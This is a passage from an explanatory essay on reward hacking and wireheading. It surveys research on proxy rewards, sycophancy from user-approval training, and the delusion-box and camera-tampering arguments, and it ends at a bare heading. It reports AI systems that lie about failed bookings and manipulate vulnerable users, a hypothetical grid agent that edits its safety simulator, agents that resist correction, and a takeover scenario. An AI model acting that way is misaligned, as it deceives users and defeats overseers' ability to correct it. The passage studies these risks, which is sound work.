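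Mild optimisation is certain to help. When the learner keeps only the best tenth, improvement is no longer guaranteed, and when it keeps only the best hundredth, the designer could lose far more than the proxy gains. The last column shows that she could also do very well. Liu and colleagues derived the limit by finding the worst reward function with the given correlation, so a designer who knows only the correlation can't get a stronger guarantee.

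The limit also doesn't apply to a policy that does something the base policy never does. The correlation carries no information about such behaviour, so the true reward for it could be arbitrarily low. This is a serious restriction because people often want a capable learner so that it will find strategies nobody has tried.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned their result into a training method that subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows with $\chi^2$. They tested it on the traffic task and three others. In a simulated pandemic, the proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns. In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy gave more weight to the price of insulin than to the patient's health. For a chatbot, the proxy was a small reward model, and a larger one stood in for the true reward. The table gives the true reward in each case, and higher is better.

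| Task | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Proxy with penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tried |

The penalty prevented hacking in all four tasks. It achieved most of the possible improvement in two, but little in the pandemic task. These results use the best penalty strength, which the researchers could identify only by checking against the true reward. Liu and colleagues instead train the learner to do well under the worst reward function that has an assumed correlation with the proxy reward. They report better worst-case results than the penalty method, but a designer still has to guess the correlation.

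The chatbot test follows a 2022 design by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who measured the effect of optimising a language model harder and harder against a reward model. The reward model's score kept rising, while the true score peaked and then fell. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the "true" score also came from a reward model, which stood in for human judges. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a learner could hack the larger reward model too, so they didn't train their chatbot on it.

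### When a fixed objective leads to catastrophe

A blocked on-ramp is easy to notice, and the designer can change the reward and try again. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* examines when a flawed reward would lead to something much worse. In its model, the designer chooses a proxy $\hat r$ before anyone knows how likely each outcome is under each policy. The agent then learns these probabilities exactly and chooses the policy with the highest expected $\hat r$. The objective is consequentialist because the reward depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brings it about.

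The paper defines catastrophe by comparing two robots. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that understands the world perfectly but maximises the output of an untrained network would rearrange everything to increase a meaningless number, probably leaving the world unrecognisable. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold $V^\dagger$, set between the performance levels of these two robots. On this account, the danger comes from competence, since an incompetent agent can't do much damage.

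The main theorem gives the least information about the designer's preferences $r^*$ that the proxy must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{p}\; D\big(V^\dagger \,\big\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\big)$$

$\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimises the best objective anyone could choose without knowing the designer's preferences or the world. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probabilities are, and here it grows as $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ approaches zero. Each outcome has a probability that a capable agent aiming for it would achieve it, averaged over the worlds that might be real, and $p$ is the highest of these probabilities.

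For example, suppose the threshold is 0.5, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ is 0.001, and $p$ is one in a billion. Then $D$ is about 4 bits, and the proxy must contain at least 4 billion bits about what the designer wants. A person's judgment of which of two answers is better supplies at most one bit. The paper's own rough estimate is far higher, at millions or billions of terabytes.

The factor $1/p$ arises because the designer has to rank outcomes without knowing which are possible. If she names one safe outcome, the agent will probably be unable to reach it. She needs a second choice, a third, and so on, until the list has around $1/p$ entries. If none of the listed outcomes is possible, the agent takes whatever scores highest among the outcomes she didn't consider, and most of those are bad.

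The paper describes a hypothetical coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid. Its reward is higher when there are fewer power cuts and when the code passes simulated safety tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then edits the simulator so that the code still passes. The designer could rule out either trick if she thought of it, but there are too many tricks to list.

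This result depends heavily on the theorem's assumptions. The theorem treats the rewards of different outcomes as independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about a nearly identical one. A second theorem relaxes this by grouping outcomes into classes within which the reward is constant. The paper argues that $p$ would still be tiny, but it assumes that all the outcomes in a class are equally attainable. That seems wrong for the classes people care about. An agent has almost no chance of producing one exact record of next year's sensor readings, but it can easily bring about some year in which the grid runs much as it does now. If a broad, safe class like that is nearly always attainable, $1/p$ is close to 1 and the theorem's requirement is very weak. The theorem also assumes that what the designer wants is independent of what is attainable, whereas people form many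 of their preferences by living in the actual world. So the theorem shows how a fixed objective could require an impossible amount of detail, but it doesn't establish that human preferences require it.

The paper proposes limiting the agent's capabilities. Its Goldilocks' Law concerns an agent penalised for straying from the best uninformed policies. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some positive amount of optimisation will do better than those policies, as long as some of those policies are better than others in the real world. The law doesn't specify the right amount. In practice, developers keep a trained model close to an earlier version of itself or stop training early, and both limit what the system can achieve. The paper also suggests updating the objective as people see what the agent does, which the theorem doesn't cover. The paper leaves open how far the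 danger applies to systems whose training ends before release, since they no longer explicitly optimise anything.

### Training on user approval

Developers have already tried a reward much like Alice's. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind its ChatGPT assistant, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

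OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave more detail. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it called an early assessment, the company said it believed the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the user ratings.

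Before the release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update based on the users' response. Approval was therefore part of both the reward and the check on the result, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on the check.

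An experiment at Meta isolates the effect of approval better. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would answer a message with a heart emoji, which happens to about one message in a thousand. This looked like a good proxy because the model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of Meta's assistant, and new users who gave more hearts were more likely to stay. The researchers then trained three versions of a model with different weights on this signal, alongside fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and gave each version at least a million real prompts.

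| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The model with the highest weight learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving, sometimes in every reply. Hearts did go up, so the reward model had predicted them correctly, but they were a poor measure of usefulness. The drop in helpfulness comes from another reward model's scores, so it doesn't directly measure harm to users, though the needless goodbyes are easy to see.

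In simulations, training on approval has led to much worse behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on ratings from simulated users. In one task, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and gave a low rating if the assistant admitted it, so the assistant learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In another, simulated users talked about their problems as they might to a therapist, and some rewarded the assistant for encouraging them to give in to drugs or violence. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

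Williams and colleagues then tried using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task this stopped the lies, but the assistant learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. Adding ordinary safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change, and for the model that targeted 2% of users, the scores did not change. The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues admit that one of their four tasks is unrealistic. But because a model learned to target just 2% of users, the danger can be real even if most real users don't behave like the simulated ones.

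In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated classifier to find conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or take over a personal decision. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

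Users gave much lower ratings than average when they showed signs of having acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message the assistant had written and immediately regretting it. They gave higher ratings than average when they had apparently come to believe something false. We would expect this if people lowered their ratings only for harm they noticed. The data can't show how the same users would have rated a better reply, and people who choose to leave ratings may not be typical.

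Developers usually train on a reward model fitted to human judgements instead of on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite the worrying kinds of reply, generated 32 answers to each, and had the reward model pick the best from larger and larger samples. Larger samples did not much change how common the worrying replies were. At least on these artificial prompts, the reward model did not favour such replies as users seemed to, but optimising its score did not remove them either.

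## When does a reward maximiser prefer the signal to the task?

Flattering users and blocking an on-ramp both raise the reward without interfering with the reward module. A learner can also manipulate the reward signal directly. The best-known case is a rat with a wire in its brain, and the word "wireheading" refers to that wire.

The National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999) describes how the psychologist James Olds discovered that rats would seek out electrical stimulation of the brain. He put a rat with an electrode in its brain in an open enclosure and used a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. The rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last burst. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported on rats that could press a bar to stimulate themselves.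 According to a textbook from Macmillan, some of Olds's rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour. Everitt and colleagues note that the rats forgot to eat and sleep.

A rat has to press the bar, perhaps by accident, before it can learn what the bar does. A planner that can predict the results of its actions, knows about the bar and cares only about reward can decide to press it without ever having done so. Researchers have worked out when such a planner would press the bar by studying idealised agents that plan extremely well and maximise reward by definition. These results do not show whether training would ever produce such an agent.

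### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a "delusion box" through which everything an agent perceives must pass. The box initially leaves observations unchanged, but as part of each action the agent can program it to replace any observation with any other. The box stands for every means by which an agent might control its own inputs, such as the tile in Aslanides's maze that lets a learner alter its sensors.

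Ring and Orseau compare four agents modelled on AIXI, the idealised learner in Armstrong's argument. The agents differ in what they value.

The reinforcement learner values reward, which arrives as a number between 0 and 1 along with its other observations. It can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step, so it only needs to be sure enough that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to this, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, which assumes that the agent would get full reward in a world without a box. So the agent will use the box at the latest when

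$$P > P\bar r + (1-P), \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work earns an average reward of 0.7, the agent will use the box once it is 77% sure the box exists, and probably sooner, because that figure is based on the most cautious assumptions about the box. If honest work earns 0.99, the figure is 99%. An agent that already received the maximum reward would gain nothing from the box.

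The goal-seeking agent scores once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and the score halves with every step of delay. Suppose the work takes ten steps, but three faked observations would pass the test. The agent will then use the box once it gives the box a probability above $2^{3-10}$, or 1 in 128. The prediction-seeking agent scores by predicting its next observation correctly, so it programs the box to show something easy to predict, such as the same picture forever.

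Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. It values observations that rule out hypotheses about the world, and it learns nothing about the world from pictures it has programmed itself.

Goals other than reward therefore also lead an agent to the box. The reinforcement learner, the goal-seeker and the predictor all have goals that the right observations satisfy, whatever produces them. The knowledge-seeker stays out of the box because it needs observations that only the outside world can supply. That doesn't make it useful to Alice, because it looks for surprises and she wants happy users.

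The reinforcement learner also has an advantage over the goal-seeker and the predictor because it can fake the reward and leave its other observations intact. The other two have to replace what they see, so they blind themselves. Ring and Orseau point out that, unlike a human drug user, the reinforcement learner keeps its ability to reason and to take in information.

That ability matters if something in the world can destroy the agent. In Ring and Orseau's simplified case, the agent's code is either the original, which keeps the reward at 1, or a "simpleton" that always sets the box to show 0. The agent then receives full reward exactly as long as its original code survives, so it behaves just like an agent whose only goal is survival. This result applies to an agent that already knows how its environment works, and Ring and Orseau argue for most of their claims without fully proving them.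 Still, it is a reason to doubt that an agent in control of its own reward would stay idle and harmless.

A trained agent may settle for the reward signal even when an ideal planner would do the task. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes agents that were rewarded for relieving internal needs. They relieved those needs but left their task unsolved, although solving it was optimal at every setting the researchers checked.

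### The box and the camera

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent already knows about the delusion box. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a capable learner would discover for itself how its reward reaches it.

Cohen and Hutter explain the argument in an article for The Conversation. They imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, and the agent receives the number as its reward. The number measures exactly what the designer cares about, so it is not a proxy.

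Two explanations fit all the rewards the agent has received so far. Its reward may equal the number on the display or the number the camera sees. The agent can test this by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the display shows 0.6. It will receive a reward of 1, because the designers connected the reward to the camera. This result rules out the display explanation, and from then on the agent will try to control what the camera sees.

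A rational agent runs this test only if the expected gain exceeds the reward it gives up. Suppose the agent gives the camera explanation a probability of 10%, honest work earns 0.6 per step, and running the test means giving up one step's reward. If the camera explanation is right, the agent gains 0.4 at every later step. With $N$ steps left, the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.4 × $N$, which exceeds 0.6 once $N$ is above 15. An agent that maximised only the next five rewards wouldn't run the test. An agent that gave the camera explanation a probability of one in a billion would run it only with more than 1.5 billion steps left.

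The full argument has six assumptions, which Cohen discusses one by one in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In simpler terms, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a person does.
2. It probably understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them.
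3. It probably doesn't start with a strong bias towards the display explanation and against the camera explanation.
4. It can test the two explanations cheaply.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any contest it is possible to win.

Assumptions 1 to 4 lead the agent to hold up the paper, and 5 and 6 lead to disaster. Asteroids, cosmic rays or people might one day disturb the camera, and the agent can always use more energy to make this less likely. Cohen expects it to do so even if that only raises its chance of full reward for the next million years from 99.9999% to 99.99999%. It would therefore compete with people for all the energy on Earth and win. This step assumes that the agent values very distant rewards and loses no reward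 for using energy. An agent that gave distant rewards much less weight would have little reason to guard against asteroids.

Assumption 3 fails for some systems. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen gives the example of a program that has never encountered anything but chess. It can explain its rewards very simply by supposing that they come from winning. The rival explanation has to include the Earth, a computer and a physical process that detects wins, and is so much more complicated that the program would be rational never to test it. But an agent that works in the real world has to understand computers and cameras anyway, so it needs to learn little more to suspect that its reward comes from what its own camera records.

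Alice could try to teach the agent that the paper doesn't count by holding up pieces of paper herself during training and pressing a button to mark those rewards as mistakes. Cohen replies that a slightly longer explanation would still fit, namely that the reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the button. He thinks it is worth investigating whether enough such complications could make the camera explanation too implausible for the agent to consider.

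Some critics reject assumption 1, arguing that an advanced agent won't form hypotheses about the source of its reward because it won't be trying to maximise reward. Cohen responds with the example of an agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games, with fifty tries at each. To do well, it has to work out quickly what earns points in the current game and then pursue that, which Cohen regards as the same thing as trying to maximise reward. The example shows that some tasks require an agent to learn on the spot what counts as success, but not whether training would make a real system care about the score itself.

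Cohen has more doubts about some of his other assumptions. In deliberately optimistic estimates, he allowed a 10% chance that assumption 1 fails for at least one in twenty very advanced agents, and a 40% chance that assumption 2 fails for at least two in five.

### Rocks, diamonds and causal diagrams

An agent that covers the camera changes only the inputs to the reward function. Everitt and colleagues call this tampering with the inputs. Their example is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. An agent tampers with the reward function when it changes the function itself or the feedback that trains it. For example, some versions of *Super Mario* have a bug that lets a player run any code by making certain moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score.

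The can-collecting robot that lets its battery die does neither of these things, because it exploits the reward function as written. (Usage of "wireheading" varies here. Everitt and colleagues mention it as a name for tampering with the reward function, while *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) applies it to any manipulation of how rewards are computed or observed.)

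Everitt and colleagues study both kinds of tampering in a small grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step, the agent receives

$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

The designer wants diamonds and no rocks, so $\theta_{\text{diamond}}$ should be +1 and $\theta_{\text{rock}}$ should be −1, but the two values start out swapped by mistake. A user in the grid corrects them if the agent visits the user. The agent can also flip either number between −1 and +1 by stepping on that number's tile.

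Suppose the grid contains one diamond and two rocks, and all three fit in the goal area. The table compares three plans by their score per step once everything is in place.

| Plan | Reward received | Score by the starting function | Score by the designer's function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the diamond number, then collect everything | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Avoid the user and collect the rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
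| Visit the user, then collect the diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |

An agent that maximises the reward it receives will flip the diamond number and collect everything. Its reasoning is sound, since this plan earns three times as much reward as the one the designer wanted.

In a world this small, one can compare the plans directly. For larger problems, Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams. Such a diagram has a node for each action, state, reward and version of the reward function, and an arrow wherever one of these can directly affect another. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to a reward it is trying to maximise. In the grid, two such paths lead from the agent's first action $A_1$ to its next reward $R_2$:

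$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$$

Here $S_2$ is the next state and $\Theta_2$ is the reward function in force at that point. The agent can affect its reward by pushing a diamond, which changes $S_2$, or by flipping a number, which changes $\Theta_2$. The designer cares about $S_2$ itself but about $\Theta_2$ only as a means. The path through $\Theta_2$ indicates a possible incentive to tamper.

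A path through the reward function makes an incentive to change it possible but not certain. For example, if the function already gave the maximum reward in every state, the agent could change it but would gain nothing. Without such a path, an agent of the kind in the diagram has no incentive to change the reward function, however capable it is. The designer can therefore try to choose an objective that removes the path.

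### Judging the future by the present reward function

At step $k$, a standard agent chooses its actions to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t)\right]$$

where $m$ is the last step and $\Theta_t$ is the reward function in force at step $t$. The agent scores each future state by the function it will have at that time, so it can raise the score by changing the function. Everitt and colleagues trace a remedy to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing programs that could rewrite all of their own code. It changes one subscript:

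$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)\right]$$

This agent scores every future state with its current reward function, so rewriting the function would not change those scores.

In the grid, the standard agent compares the plans by the reward received and chooses the one that earns 3. The repaired agent compares them by the starting function. Flipping the diamond number is worth only 1 to it, because the starting function counts the diamond as −1. Collecting the rocks is worth 2, so the agent does that and leaves the tiles alone.

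This is the worst of the three plans by the designer's function. The repaired agent protects its starting function, which was wrong. It walks round the user because it foresees that a corrected version of itself would collect the diamond, which the agent currently counts as a loss.

Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that accepts correction. It too scores the future by its present reward function, but it plans as if it would keep acting on that function even after being corrected. It therefore sees no benefit in avoiding the user or stepping on the tiles. It passes the user, receives the correction, and collects the diamond as the designer intended. But it also won't protect its reward function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues leave designers to decide whether protection from accidents or openness to correction matters more.

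Both versions of the repair rely on assumptions about the world. One is that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can inspect it, the agent may have a reason to rewrite it after all. Häggström's paperclip machine, for example, changes its goal because its captor will make paperclips in return.

Cohen calls tampering with the reward function a "phantom" problem for agents that plan with a model of the world. If the designers give such an agent a fixed reward function, he argues, the agent doesn't need to learn a model of that function, so it will never treat the function as something it could change. He worries about the function's inputs instead. His argument works for a fixed function, but an agent that has to anticipate its users' updates has a reason to model how the function changes.

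### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently intelligent system would protect its goals, because its future self is more likely to achieve a goal it still holds. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows when this is true. The agents in the paper can replace their own goal at any step. The goal is a utility function, which scores every course of events between 0 and 1. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this score is the latest reward.

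They describe three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Scores the future by | Foresees that a new goal would change its actions? | Attitude to changing its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Makes no difference | Seeks an easier goal |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | No | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Yes | Refuses harmful changes |

One example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a program. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the agent expects to score 0.6 per step if it keeps playing properly, and the discount rate is 0.9. Playing properly is then worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6.

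The hedonistic agent types the command, because it will use the new function to score everything that follows, and a score of 1 at every step is worth 10. Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that this is always an optimal choice for such an agent, since no course of action can score more than 1 per step. Afterwards the agent has no reason to play well, and in the worst case its only goal is to survive so that it keeps receiving scores.

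The realistic agent scores the same future by the function it has now. It predicts that a future self content with any result would play carelessly and earn, say, 0.1 per step by its current function. The command is then worth 1, compared with 6 for honest play, so the agent refuses. Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, it will switch only to policies that are just as good by its original goal. Hibbard proved in 2012 that some optimal policy makes no changes to itself. The newer theorem is stronger because it covers every optimal policy, so the guarantee doesn't depend on which one the agent picks.

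The ignorant agent also uses its present function, but it doesn't foresee that the command would affect how it plays. It expects a score of 6 either way, so it might type the command for no reason. Everitt, Filan and colleagues regard this as a serious fault, because the agent could also damage its own circuits without expecting any loss. Yet an agent that accepts correction in the grid of rocks and diamonds has the same structure. An agent indifferent to changes in its goal won't resist a good change, but it won't avoid a bad one either.

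The realistic agent's refusal causes trouble whenever its original goal is wrong, because it will resist designers who try to correct the goal. If they planned to improve its utility function as it learned more about what people want, it would prefer to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. This is one reason to let the agent treat reward as evidence about a fixed but unknown goal, as *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes. A realistic agent may also stop exploring if it expects exploration to lower its score.

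The theorem also doesn't stop the agent from faking its inputs. The chess agent's goal is to receive high rewards, and it can keep that goal while altering the chess program to give a reward of 1 after every move, so a future self with the same goal would approve of the change.

### Scoring beliefs instead of observations

In a second version of the rocks and diamonds grid, the agent sees only a few squares at a time, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to its view, which Everitt and colleagues compare to taping pictures to a camera lens. It earns the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. An agent that evaluates future outcomes with its current reward function would do the same, because that function counts fake diamonds as real ones.

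Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, points out that the delusion box is precisely analogous to the wire in the rat's brain only for agents that have a reward signal. A year earlier, he had proposed a different kind of agent, whose utility function applies to a model of the world instead of to raw observations. The agent forms beliefs about the state of the world from its past actions and observations, and the utility function scores those beliefs.

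Suppose the agent tapes pictures of four diamonds to its lens while the goal area is empty. A reward function that counts diamonds in the image gives it a reward of 4. But the agent remembers taping the pictures, so it may believe there is only a 2% chance that the goal area contains a real diamond. If the reward is instead this probability, observations affect it only as evidence about the diamond, and the agent receives 0.02. It can raise the reward to nearly 1 by removing the pictures, pushing the real diamond into the goal area and checking that it is there.

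An agent rewarded for its beliefs might try to change how it forms them. To prevent this, Everitt and colleagues again have the agent evaluate the future with its present model of the world, so it gains nothing from a new model in which diamonds are everywhere. But an agent that foresees the effects of a new model may again resist changes, including improvements, because its reward function was written for the old model and the new one may represent the same belief differently. For example, the old model might represent 90% confidence that the diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1), and the new one as (0.1, 0.9). The unchanged reward function would then reward the agent for keeping the diamond out.

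The designer also has to write a reward function that reads the agent's beliefs correctly. This is easy if the model contains an entry labelled "diamond in goal area", but much harder if the beliefs are thousands of unlabelled numbers inside a neural network. If the reward function misreads some of them, the agent can score well by forming beliefs that the function wrongly counts as success. The beliefs also can't contain more than the agent's experience reveals. Training a model to predict observations doesn't push it to track whether a user is happy if nothing the agent could ever observe depends on it.

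Cohen rejects the proposal as unworkable in general because he thinks designers would have to give the agent a perfect model of the world, which nobody can write. This seems too strong, since Everitt and colleagues explicitly allow for models that the agent learns. But the agent's beliefs are hard to read from a learned model, so his objection still has force.

Even if all of this worked, it would only stop the agent from tampering. Alice's assistant would still flatter its users, as it did when she locked the ratings database.

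## Does training on reward produce a system that wants reward?

Engineers run an algorithm that adjusts a policy in response to reward, then use the resulting policy. They don't install reward as its goal. But the argument that a learner can ignore the designer's goal without making a mistake depends on reward being the learner's only goal.

### What reward does to a policy

Developers often train language models with policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. The policy is a function $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ that gives the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a neural network. After the learner takes action $a_t$ and collects the return $G_t$, the simplest of these methods, REINFORCE, makes this change:

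$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(G_t - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Moving the weights in the direction given by the last factor makes the action just taken more probable. The learning rate $\alpha$ and the difference $G_t - b$ set how far to move them. The baseline $b$ is usually an average of recent returns, so an action that turns out better than usual becomes more probable in similar situations, and one that turns out worse becomes less probable.

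Suppose the can-collecting robot has a single adjustable number $\theta$, and grabs a can it sees on a desk with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. When $\theta$ is 0, this probability is 0.5. The robot grabs the can and earns a return of 1. If the baseline is 0 and the learning rate is 0.4, $\theta$ rises by 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.2, which raises the probability to 0.55. A return of 5 would have raised it to 0.73. If the baseline had been 1, a return of 1 would have left $\theta$ unchanged.

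Training uses reward to update the robot's policy, but reward isn't part of the policy, and nothing inside the robot has to represent it. The policy takes in a camera image and outputs a probability, so an engineer could disconnect the reward module after training and the robot would keep grabbing cans. A Q-learner is different because it stores estimates of the return and acts on them.

The update formula shows that training on reward doesn't have to produce a policy that represents reward, but nothing rules it out. A large network may contain a prediction of how a grader will score its answer. If acting on that prediction brings higher returns, the same update will strengthen the tendency to act on it.

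### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, a safety researcher, thinks training on reward usually won't produce a policy that aims at reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Other researchers call such systems reward-seekers, though some use that term more loosely. Turner's definition is about choices, so an agent could meet it without explicitly representing reward.

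In one of Turner's examples, a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts trash in a bin. At those moments the robot's network is probably processing information about trash, bins and the position of its arm, so the reward strengthens computations about those things. Later the robot learns that the button exists and that pressing it would reinforce whatever it had just done. Turner sees no reason why the robot would want that, because its training has never strengthened a choice made in order to get the button pressed.

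Training selects for high reward, but Turner argues that this need not produce a system that wants reward, since evolution selected for reproductive success without producing creatures that aim at it. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for everything that goes with it, such as heading for desks in an office where every can stands on one.

Theorems guarantee that some learning algorithms reach the highest-return policy, but only if the learner explores thoroughly. Turner points out that if such theorems applied to people, everyone would travel to the other side of the world to take a very rewarding drug just because it existed. A real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. An agent that already wants tidy rooms also has a reason to leave the button alone, just as the realistic agents had a reason not to replace their utility functions.

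Turner accepts that AIXI would maximise reward, but doubts that real training tends towards anything like AIXI. He also expects trained agents to have some weaker desire for reward alongside their main desires. In 2023 he added that the essay is about model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy without learning a model of the world to plan with. In one of his footnotes, Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner shaped the essay, remarks that the robot might well seize the button to stop people from changing its values. This complicates any test of Turner's view, because the robot could tamper with the button without wanting reward.

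### How a desire for reward could arise

Turner himself describes one way a system could come to want reward. If someone bites into a pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, the reward strengthens that thought along with the thoughts about pizza. In 2022 he saw no more reason for an agent early in training to think about reward than about the blue walls of its training room. A language model, however, learns about exams, marks and software tests from human writing before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner said in 2022 that he had not analysed this case. By 2025 he accepted that pretraining makes thoughts about reward possible from the start, and that training on human feedback may well reinforce them.

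Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in a comment on the essay that a system that understands the world well will tend to earn more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Suppose a grader rewards what the user wants on 95 coding tasks out of 100 and something else on the other five. A system that always does what the grader rewards earns 100 points, five more than one that always does what the user wants. Training updates favor the higher-scoring behavior. The difference disappears only if the grader is perfect, which Christiano called an extremely strong condition.

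Byrnes replied that the order of events matters. If reward and task completion coincide in the first examples, the agent may come to want completion, or reward, or both. A clever enough agent that wants completion may then avoid the experiences that would change what it wants. Lukas Finnveden answered that this is plausible if reward and completion differ only rarely and dramatically, for example when an agent seizes control of its reward, but less plausible if they differ slightly all the time. A system that learns from human feedback can almost always get a little more reward by working out what the rater will like. Finnveden's argument seems right for language models, which can't avoid graders with small flaws and so keep meeting cases in which attention to the grader increases reward.

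Training may also favour an aim like reward because it is simple. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) points out that every kind of training task can strengthen a single goal that applies in every context. Arithmetic, coding and essays can all strengthen a liking for high scores, whereas only arithmetic strengthens a liking for correct sums. But simplicity also favours several aims close to reward. A system might want a high reward for the whole task, a high return on its present action, or to be the version that developers deploy. When training gives a single reward at the end of a task, as is standard for language models, a system that cares about the return on each action behaves exactly like one that cares about the reward for the whole task. A system with several narrower motives could score just as well. Simplicity is therefore a reason to take reward-seeking seriously,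 but no one knows how strongly training favours simple aims.

### What a planner consults

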